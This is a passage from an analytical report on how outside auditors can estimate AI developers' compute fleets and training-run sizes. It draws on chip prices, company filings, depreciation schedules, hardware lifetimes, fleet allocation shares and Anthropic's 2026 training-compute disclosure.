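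CoreWeave also had chips waiting for power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs including these, or 852,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that 79,000 GPUs were waiting, but its totals with and without them differ by only 23,000. Its power figures suggest that around 31,000 GPUs were waiting, equivalent to roughly 79,000 H100s, so the 79,000 is probably in H100-equivalents. An auditor who treated it as a number of GPUs and converted it to H100-equivalents would more than double the estimate of the waiting stock.

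### Catching a bad report by division

Dividing the reported price by the number of chips is a quick test of any news story that gives both. The *Financial Times* figures for Oracle's Abilene order, $40 billion for 400,000 GB200s, come to $100,000 each, about twice the usual cost. Google reportedly ordered the same number of GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. The $40 billion is also more than Oracle's entire capital expenditure in the year to November 2025.

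Dividing spending by the number of GPUs can show that the two figures are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The cost of buildings and power could explain part of the gap. If racks cost $47,000 per GPU and make up 70% of a site's cost, the whole site costs about $67,000 per GPU, or $27 billion for 400,000 GPUs.

Some companies spend more than that. CoreWeave told investors to expect $30 billion to $35 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and about 850 megawatts of new capacity. If it fills that capacity with B300s, it will spend about $80,000 to $93,000 per GPU, though some of the money may pay for equipment that enters service in 2027. So $100,000 is far too high for a GB200 alone, but only somewhat high if it includes the GPU's share of supporting infrastructure.

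A report can also understate costs. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the cost of the first two clusters at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre at $2.7 million per megawatt, based on an earlier draft of the company's listing document. It calculates that the $1.25 billion Anthropic pays SpaceX every month would cover the company's AI infrastructure spending in under a month.

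SpaceX lists those clusters as 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts and 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the 430 megawatts would cost $1.16 billion, or about $5,300 per GPU. The chips cost roughly ten times that, so the per-megawatt rate must cover construction only. Adding $47,000 for each GPU brings the total to about $11.5 billion, which Anthropic's payments would cover in nine months.

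### What the 2026 filings add

SpaceX's filing is unusually helpful because it separates AI capital expenditure from spending on rockets and satellites. AI capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next* (2026) gives $463 million for 2023 and $5.6 billion for 2024, so the total from 2023 through March 2026 is $26.5 billion.

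If 70% of that went on computing equipment, SpaceX spent $18.6 billion on it. At prices that include servers, this would buy about 530,000 GPUs if they were all H100s at $35,000 each, or 350,000 if they were all GB300s at $53,000 each. The published counts fall between these two estimates. SpaceX rents about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic. The newsletter robonomics places 95,000 of these at Colossus 2, which leaves 230,000 at Colossus 1. Adding the two clusters at Colossus 2 brings the total to 450,000.

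The match may be the result of two errors that cancel out. SpaceX financed some chips through leases, which its capital expenditure may leave out. It also planned to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and may already have paid for some of them by March. An auditor with access to the company would check both before relying on the match.

The filing also provides a check on the power figures from CoreWeave. SpaceX's clusters work out to 1,300 watts per H100, 1,909 per GB200 and 2,000 per GB300, which is 8% to 12% less than Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave. Applying CoreWeave's figures to SpaceX's capacity would therefore undercount its chips by about a tenth.

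Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware, so its compute expense is more informative than its capital expenditure, but that expense is growing so fast that the period matters. Forlini reports that $5.6 billion of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 fell in the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Spending therefore rose by 70% from one quarter to the next. Doubling the half-year total would give $17.8 billion a year, well below the second quarter's annual rate of $22.4 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the half-year total went to serving customers.

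Anthropic's commitments are much larger but harder to convert into a number of chips. Forlini lists $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 and last between one and twenty years. Spread over five years, that is $83 billion a year, and over twenty it is $21 billion. Commitments that cover a fixed period are more useful. For example, Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for the data centres it is setting up with partners, an average of $25 billion a year, though the rent covers more than chips.

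A commitment in megawatts is easier to convert into accelerator numbers. capefearadvisors found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf. If all of that power is for computing equipment, the site could run about 178,000 B300s. The landlord will deliver the capacity in stages during 2027 and 2028, so it adds nothing to a ceiling for 2026.

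PitchBook (2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed a prospectus, but confidentially. A confidential filing gives an outsider no figures to work with.

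## Reading age and retirement from depreciation schedules

To estimate a company's whole fleet from one year's capital expenditure, an outsider needs to know what the company bought in earlier years and how much of it still runs. Depreciation charges give some evidence on both. Companies usually use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount in each year of an asset's useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, for which the annual depreciation charge is $10,000 with a four-year life and $5,000 with an eight-year life.

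### Recovering cost and age

An outsider can run the same arithmetic backwards:

original cost ≈ annual charge × useful life

average age ≈ accumulated depreciation ÷ annual charge

Accumulated depreciation is the total depreciation charged so far on equipment still on the books. Suppose a company has servers that cost $30 billion, has depreciated $12 billion of that, and charges $6 billion a year. The servers have a five-year life ($30 billion ÷ $6 billion) and an average age of two years ($12 billion ÷ $6 billion).

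Stock Analysis on Net, a financial data site, notes that this estimate of age is accurate only for straight-line depreciation. The estimate of cost can also be too low. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that companies depreciate only the part of the cost they don't expect to recover by selling the equipment. If the company expected to sell its servers for 10% of their cost, it would charge $5.4 billion a year, and the first formula would give a cost of $27 billion.

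### From purchases by year to chip generations

Many purchase histories fit an average age of two years. At the end of 2025, the company could have bought half its servers in 2023 and half in 2024, or half in 2022 and half in 2025. A series of annual reports can separate these cases:

purchases = rise in original cost + cost of equipment retired

If the company retires only fully depreciated equipment, the amount retired is the opening accumulated depreciation plus the year's charge minus the closing accumulated depreciation.

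Suppose the servers on the company's books had an original cost of $22 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the end. Accumulated depreciation rose from $8.8 billion to $12 billion, and the depreciation charge for the year was $5.2 billion. The company therefore retired $2 billion of servers (8.8 + 5.2 − 12) and bought $10 billion.

The year's depreciation charge of $5.2 billion is below the $6 billion in the first example because the new servers were in use for only half of 2025 on average. Using it in the formulas would give a life of 5.8 years and an average age of 2.3 years. For a company that is growing fast, four times the last quarter's charge is a better input.

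Repeating the calculation for earlier years might give the purchases below. The prices include servers and follow the ranges in the previous section, and the last column uses 16-bit speeds.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Assumed chip and price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 4 | A100, $25,000 | 160,000 | 50,000 |
| 2022 | 4 | A100, $25,000 | 160,000 | 50,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | H100, $34,000 | 147,000 | 147,000 |
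| 2024 | 7 | H100, $29,000 | 241,000 | 241,000 |
| 2025 | 10 | GB200, $47,000 | 213,000 | 538,000 |
| **Total** | **30** | | **921,000** | **1.03 million** |

The A100s account for 27% of the cost but only 10% of the computing power. An outsider who divided the whole $30 billion by the price of a GB200 would get 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is 57% too high. At about $53,000, a GB300 bought in 2026 provided roughly 1.6 times as much throughput per dollar as an H100 bought in 2023.

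### What the published balances show

Real accounts are less detailed. edgar.tools, a website that republishes company filings, has the property tables for Amazon (edgar.tools, 2026) and Meta (*Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports one figure for "technical infrastructure", and about 60% of it is servers and network equipment, according to the note that edgar.tools republishes.

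| Servers and network equipment, at cost | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $113.2 billion | $172.5 billion | $59.3 billion |
| Meta | $68.4 billion | $98.0 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Alphabet (60% of technical infrastructure) | $85.1 billion | $122.2 billion | $37.1 billion |

Each increase is the minimum cost of the equipment that entered service in 2025, because retirements reduce the balance. At least 30% of each company's equipment, by cost, was therefore less than a year old. This newer equipment probably made up a higher share of computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024.

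Meta's balance also helps narrow the earlier estimate of its purchases. That estimate put Meta's 2025 spending on AI servers at $33.1 billion in the middle case and $50.4 billion in the high case. The balance rose by only $29.6 billion, and that includes ordinary servers. Retirements and chips not yet in service could explain the difference in the middle case. In the high case, they would have to account for $20.8 billion. Meta's construction in progress grew by $23.7 billion, but much of that was presumably buildings, so the high case looks unlikely.

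The average-age formula is harder to apply because neither Amazon nor Meta splits accumulated depreciation by type of asset. Stock Analysis on Net applies it to all of Amazon's property together and gets an average useful life of 13 years and an average age of four. Amazon's servers have useful lives of five to six years and its buildings up to forty, so these averages are not good estimates for either.

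An outsider can set an upper limit on the age of Meta's servers and network assets. If all $57.3 billion of Meta's accumulated depreciation related to these assets, it would equal 58% of their cost, or 3.2 years of a 5.5-year life. The true figure must be lower because some of the depreciation relates to buildings.

### When the accounts change and the chips don't

Extending a server's useful life from 5 to 5.5 years cuts the annual charge on a new server by 9%. The cut is larger for older servers, because the company spreads their remaining book value over the remaining years.

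If all $30 billion of servers in the first example were exactly two years old, the remaining $18 billion would be spread over 3.5 years instead of three, and the annual charge would fall by 14%, to $5.14 billion. Multiplying that charge by 5.5 gives an original cost of $28.3 billion, which is $1.7 billion too low. Dividing the $12 billion already depreciated by the same charge gives an average age of 2.3 years, which is four months too high.

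Meta made this change in January 2025 and expected it to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* gives the final figure as $2.92 billion. A 9% cut in depreciation on $68.4 billion of equipment would have been only $1.2 billion. The larger effect on older servers explains at least part of the difference.

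| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Up from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | No change in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Adopted in 2023 |

The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick*, and Bloomberg's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) confirms Microsoft's 2022 change.

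According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon raised the useful life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024, then returned to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the pace of development in AI. The 2025 change added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. According to a filing on CapEdge, Amazon also extended the life of its heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen in 2025, which it expected to add about $0.9 billion to operating income. An outsider who looked only at total depreciation would have seen the two 2025 changes partly cancel out.

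Amazon doesn't say how much equipment it moved to a five-year life, but the extra depreciation gives a rough estimate. Shortening the life of new equipment from six years to five raises annual depreciation by one-thirtieth of the purchase price. The change added $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 and about $510 million in the fourth. Annualizing the fourth-quarter figure and multiplying by thirty gives about $61 billion, or a third of Amazon's servers and network equipment. The true figure is probably lower, because the change adds more depreciation per dollar of purchase price on older equipment. Some of the equipment may not be AI hardware, but the extra depreciation more than doubled during the year while servers and network equipment as a whole grew by 52%.

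In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, which means that more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure but not operating leases, so it lowered its forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion even though its investment plans hadn't otherwise changed. The lower forecast therefore doesn't imply fewer chips.

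### Chips that outlive their book value, or die before it

Amazon's balance includes the original cost of fully depreciated assets, some of which may still be running. Its annual depreciation charge excludes them, so multiplying that charge by the useful life leaves them out of the estimate. Calcalist reports that Meta has extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years. If Meta depreciates those servers over 5.5 years, they will run for another year and a half with no depreciation charge.

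An idle cluster can also keep its full book value, as long as the group of assets it belongs to earns enough. Under US rules, a company writes equipment down if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it falls below book value. Rajgopal notes that this test usually covers groups of assets, not single chips. A write-down doesn't prove that the chips have stopped running, either, because they may only be earning less than the company expected.

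Company-wide figures give some idea of how much equipment leaves the books. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft recorded $22.0 billion of depreciation, but its accumulated depreciation rose by only $17.2 billion. The other $4.8 billion presumably belonged to property it sold or scrapped, including buildings and furniture. For comparison, its computer equipment and software had cost $93.8 billion at the start of that year.

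### Burry's case for shorter lives

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that the big technology companies were overstating the lives of their chips. Nvidia releases new products every two or three years, yet the companies had been lengthening their depreciation periods. Burry called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the practice would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. For the company with $30 billion of servers, a three-year life would raise the annual charge from $6 billion to $10 billion.

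Fortune (2026) describes a similar argument by the investment researcher Chris Brightman, who thinks AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. He considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital.

According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The Stack reported that Microsoft gave a similar reason when it moved to a six-year schedule in 2022. Still, INDmoney reports that in 2025 Nadella was wary of tying Microsoft to a single generation of chips that would take four or five years to depreciate. Amazon also partly conceded Burry's point about the pace of change when it returned to five years for some equipment.

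Cooper isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. An asset's useful life is how long a particular company plans to use it, so Amazon and Meta can give different lives to similar servers without either being wrong. A company that chooses too long a life will have to report the loss later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. Cooper is concerned that US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a data centre separately, which could make depreciation charges too low in the early years.

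Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a compute ceiling. Rajgopal points out that old chips that still work don't prove the accounting is right, and Burry could be right about profits even if every chip keeps running. Brightman's test includes the purchase cost, but the company can't recover that by switching the chip off, so it makes sense to keep running an old chip while it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same power.

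### Evidence on failures, retirement and resale

Cloud companies have kept earlier chips for much longer than three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the older K80 after about seven. The chips still worked when they were retired. Nvidia had also stopped supporting the V100's generation in new versions of its main programming software, which makes old chips less useful for training new models.

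In Meta's Llama 3 report, 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory over 54 days, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. This is often misread as a 9% annual failure rate for H100s. Most memory errors need only a restart, so these interruptions aren't permanent failures.

The study of 1,056 GPUs mentioned earlier counted actual replacements. It covered 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and six chips needed replacing. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on two failures, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Over five years without replacements, a fleet would lose 4% of its chips at 0.82% a year, 14% at 3% and 38% at 9%.

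At Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, 27,756 V100s ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip can detect but not correct. This suggests that accelerators can remain reliable as they age, though a V100 uses less than half the power of an H100, and newer chips may wear differently.

Resale prices would be good evidence of what old chips are worth, but Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages and gluts move prices a lot. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when the earliest H100s were more than three years old, which suggests that chips still have value at that age. But the rise also reflects a shortage. Microsoft said in July that demand for its computing still exceeded supply, and old chips could lose their value quickly if that changed.

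### What each answer does to a ceiling

If the company in the table switched off every chip after three years, it would lose all its A100s by the end of 2025, and its ceiling would fall by 10%. If it kept chips for eight years, the auditor would have to add back the $2 billion of servers that the company removed from its books in 2025. Those might be 80,000 A100s, which would raise the ceiling by about 2.5%. Both effects are smaller than the 28% difference between the low and high prices for an H100 in 2024.

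Lifetimes matter this little because most of the company's computing power comes from its newest chips. If the computing power a company buys triples every year, chips from more than three years ago make up only about 4% of its total purchases. If it buys the same amount every year, assuming a three-year life gives half the ceiling that a six-year life does. The choice of lifetime will therefore matter more if growth in chip purchases slows.

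Treating fully depreciated chips as retired already matters for a small developer with old hardware. Suppose a developer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and none since, and says that it did no training run above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days of 2026. An auditor who assumed that chips are retired after three years would count none and accept the claim. But if the A100s still work, they could do up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits in those 90 days, more than twice the threshold.

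Old chips therefore count toward the ceiling, like any other doubtful batch, until a sales invoice, a scrapping certificate or an empty rack shows they are gone. If the developer sold them, they count toward the buyer's fleet from the day the buyer starts using them.

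## How much of a fleet one training run uses

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At peak 16-bit speed, they could do 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, or 3,800 times the EU threshold. But some of those chips were not yet installed, many were rented to cloud customers or running models for users, and others were running small experiments. To guess the size of Google's largest training run, an outsider has to estimate how many chips are in each of these groups.

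### From chips owned to chips in a run

The estimate is a chain of shares:

chips in one run = chips owned × share in operation × share given to the AI laboratory × share used for research × share of research chips working on the run

The ceiling formula then converts the number of these chips into FLOP, using a realistic utilisation. For a developer that rents its chips, the calculation starts with the number of chips available under its contracts.

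Epoch AI has estimated the first two shares for Google and Meta. Neither company publishes the other two, so the table uses OpenAI's. Each percentage is a share of the row above, and the figures are in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| In operation | 3.42 million (69%) | 1.72 million (74%) |
| Used by the AI laboratory | 1.58 million (46%) | 0.89 million (52%) |
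| Used for research (OpenAI's 50%) | 0.79 million | 0.45 million |
| Working on one 90-day run (40%, derived from OpenAI) | 0.32 million | 0.18 million |

On these figures, one run would use about 6% of Google's chips or 8% of Meta's. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, the run would total 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP at Google and 5.5 × 10^26 at Meta. This assumes that the companies' other chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. The ceiling, with every owned chip running at its 16-bit peak, is 39 times the estimated run for Google and 32 times for Meta.

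Most of these shares are management decisions, so they don't lower a compute ceiling, because the ceiling includes any chips Google could have switched to training. The shares are more useful for judging whether a high claim is believable. If Google said it had trained a model with 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, the run would have needed about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. That is nearly everything Google had running, so its cloud customers would have noticed.

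### Google's and Meta's other work

Epoch AI calculates the share of chips in operation from the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, which it estimates at six weeks to six months. The share also depends on how much the fleet grows during that delay. If the fleet grows by 45%, only 69% of it is running at the end, compared with 91% if it grows by 10%. An auditor who built the ceiling from in-service dates has already excluded chips that weren't running and shouldn't apply this share as well.

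Epoch AI attributes 46% of Alphabet's machine-learning compute to Google DeepMind. It started from a statement by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of that compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 35% of the Google Cloud half to DeepMind, because Google Cloud serves DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses, and 57% of the other half. The 35% and the 57% are mostly judgement, and Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind is 1.01 million to 2.55 million H100-equivalents.

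An estimate by SemiAnalysis suggests that the table's 0.79 million for DeepMind's research is too low. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of Google's compute, and Epoch AI takes that share to include other research. Applied to the chips in operation, it gives 1.37 million. That would leave only about 200,000 of Epoch AI's total for DeepMind to serve Gemini, so either SemiAnalysis's share is too high or Epoch AI's total is too low.

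The other evidence is financial. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google also pays less for computing because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind probably had around a million H100-equivalents for research, though it calls the evidence weak because nobody outside Google knows how much of the money was spent on computing.

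Meta uses a large part of its fleet for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that these systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI laboratory. Meta said in early 2025 that most of the year's capital expenditure would support its core business, but that spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show how Meta divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 33% to 81%.

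The laboratory may also have had rented chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 91,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring the laboratory's total to about a million. Epoch AI also gives a 25% chance that no rented capacity was running by the end of 2025. An auditor inside Meta could replace these estimates with records from the software that assigns jobs to chips.

### Research, serving and final runs

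About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, and the rest mainly to serving users. Epoch AI estimates the research half at roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, OpenAI spent around $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion on research, or 74%.

The share also differs between companies. Downing reports that research and development took most of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so applying OpenAI's 50% to Anthropic would probably understate its research compute. Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the numbers the company publishes, and says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers from within the company.

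Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Final runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

At $2 per H100-hour, the year's $6.8 billion would rent enough chip time for 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP at 16-bit peak. The $500 million for final training runs would produce about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The ceiling for the year is therefore 34 times the total for all the final runs, and a larger multiple of any single run.

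Experiments take up so much of a fleet because a failed large run is expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a company wants to be sure its methods work before it commits to a long pre-training run. Epoch AI's Josh You adds that the big companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipes.

The 10% is a share of a whole year's research compute, so it can't be applied directly to a 90-day ceiling. A single run would take about 10% of the year's total if it used 40% of the research chips for 90 days, or 20% for 180 days. The table uses 40% because its ceiling covers 90 days. That is probably too high for OpenAI's largest run, since the $500 million covered several models.

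The share also depends on what counts as a final run. Epoch AI includes only the run that produced each model's released version, not the experimental runs done to prepare for it. This is narrower than the EU's definition in one respect, because Epoch AI puts the compute for generating synthetic data in the other 90%.

That 90% also covers any large model that OpenAI trained but did not release. If a tenth of the remaining $4.5 billion had gone to one such model, its training run would have been nearly as large as the runs of all the released models combined. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that no run exceeded a threshold.

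The 10% share is not constant either. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate covers one company for one year. It projected that OpenAI's research compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If final runs had cost $500 million again, their share would have fallen to about 6%. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so an outsider who assumed that OpenAI's largest run grew with its fleet would have expected an increase instead of a decrease.

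### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. This disclosure gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a fleet with actual runs. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

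Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, based mainly on its reported power capacity. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that fleet could do about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, which is at least 37 times the compute of one of these runs. At its peak 8-bit rate, it could do at most 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in the same period, more than 180 times the compute of one run.

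The ratio depends on when Anthropic trained the model. A model released early in 2026 may have been trained in mid-2025, when the fleet was smaller. If Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents then, halfway along a steady growth curve from 209,000 at the end of 2024, the fleet could have done 15 such runs in 90 days.

The gap is wider for later models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to almost $10 billion in the third. In May, Epoch AI expected the computing capacity of both Anthropic and OpenAI to grow about fourfold over the year. Fourfold growth from 1.19 million H100-equivalents would give 4.8 million, enough to complete nearly 150 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days.

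A single training run can also be a small share of a developer's compute spending. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. That is 1.6% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the end-2025 fleet could still have done 12 such runs in 90 days.

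Nesov's comment also shows how an outside estimate can be too high. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, but after the disclosure thought 25,000 H100s at 16-bit precision more likely. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that gives 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. The lower chip count and the change of precision each halved the estimate, and an asset register would not have helped to correct either assumption.

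Judging compute from a model's abilities is also unreliable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives figures from Kaplan's post for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Someone who assumed that each improvement came from a bigger pre-training run would have overestimated the compute.

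According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes post-training. It isn't clear whether the figure also includes generating synthetic data, or training a larger model that Anthropic then distilled into a smaller one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic sometimes continues training an older model instead of starting again. If so, the additional training for a new release could use less than 10^26 FLOP even if the model's total is higher.

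Anthropic has some reason to give a low figure, since California's law applies to models above 10^26 FLOP and a company preparing to sell shares may want to look efficient. The first motive is less convincing because, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has proposed since June that regulation should cover large developers' models at 10^25 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. For a fleet this large, hardware records can't show whether the figure is accurate.

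### The largest run's share of the world's training

Kumar and Manning start with all the AI training in the world and work down to the largest run. Their forecast of how many models will pass each threshold uses the "largest model share", which is the training compute of the year's largest model divided by the total for all models released that year. For 2023, they put Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the total at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, a share of 37%.

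The share was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning discard the 78% for 2018 as an outlier. For 2025 to 2028 they assume a range of 5% to 50%, with values near the bottom more likely, because they expect more companies to train models at the largest scale. At most two developers could train a model that large in the same year if the share were 50%, and at most twenty if it were 5%.

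The 5 to 50 per cent range isn't a share of one company's fleet, and using it that way gives bad estimates. Anthropic's fleet could do 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so the range would put a training run between 1.8 × 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of the company's 2026 models are below 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

To estimate the size of the largest run from the world's stock of chips, an outsider also needs to know how much of the chips' work is training. Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training released models, and the rest to experiments, serving users and other work. Multiplying that 40% by the largest model's share of training compute gives 2% to 20% of the world's AI compute for the largest run.

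Epoch AI's chip counts suggest that 2% to 20% is too high an estimate of the largest training run's share of a year's available compute. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they could do 2.0 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, so the largest run would be between 4 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast is far lower, with a median of two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and none above 10^28. It builds on estimates for released models, which account for much less compute than the hardware could supply.

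The 40% is the most doubtful assumption. It comes from Romeo Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, while Epoch AI's GATE model uses 90% for 2024. Kumar and Manning suggest that the 90% may include experiments. For OpenAI in 2024, the share that went to final runs was about 7%. Using 7% instead of 40% would put the largest run between 7 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is closer to Kumar and Manning's forecast. However, one company's share may not represent the whole industry.

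Kumar and Manning also ran the forecast with GATE's shares, but the results they printed match those of another test with different settings. At least one set is probably a copying error, so readers can't tell from the paper how much the choice of shares affects the forecast.

The paper acknowledges that it has little data, often only six yearly values. Its database also covers only notable models, which makes the yearly totals too low and the largest model's share too high. In a check on past years, its 90% ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but the statistical model had been fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which makes this result less impressive.

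Kumar and Manning forecast that between 12 and 38 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a median of 24. Anthropic's disclosure is a small test of that forecast on new data. If most of a leading developer's releases are below 10^26 FLOP, the true number may be towards the low end of the range, unless other developers needed much more compute for similar models.

### The largest connected cluster

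An auditor who knows where the chips are and how they are connected can lower the estimate of the maximum share of a fleet that one training run could use, without guessing the developer's priorities. In pre-training, the chips process different pieces of data at the same time. After each step, which usually takes seconds, they must combine their adjustments to the model's parameters before starting the next. This requires very fast connections, so developers normally pre-train a model on one cluster, a group of chips on the same high-speed network.

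Network diagrams and the purchase records for switches and optical cables show which locations in the register are connected. The auditor can then calculate a compute ceiling for the largest connected group instead of the whole fleet.

In late 2024, for example, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 15% of Meta's AI computing power at the time. At 16-bit peak, the whole fleet could do about 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but the cluster could do only 7.7 × 10^26. If Meta had claimed a 16-bit pre-training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in that period, the claim would have been below the fleet's maximum but above the cluster's, so only a check against the cluster would have exposed it.

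The auditor would have to check the 100,000 figure. Meta had earlier announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether Meta merged them into the new 100,000-chip cluster. If they were separate but Meta could connect all three, the largest group would have 148,000 chips and the ceiling would be 48% higher. A run may also use far fewer chips than the available cluster has. Llama 3.1 405B used up to 16,384 chips, about two-thirds of one of the 24,000-chip clusters.

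The limit is less useful for Anthropic because its largest site is so big. The 470,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Project Rainier campus were 39% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the campus could do 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, 14 times as much as a 10^26 FLOP training run needs.

Chips at the same address aren't necessarily on one network. Project Rainier's chips are spread over many buildings, and Amazon may have divided them into several clusters. Until the auditor sees the network diagram, the safe assumption is that one run can use the whole campus.

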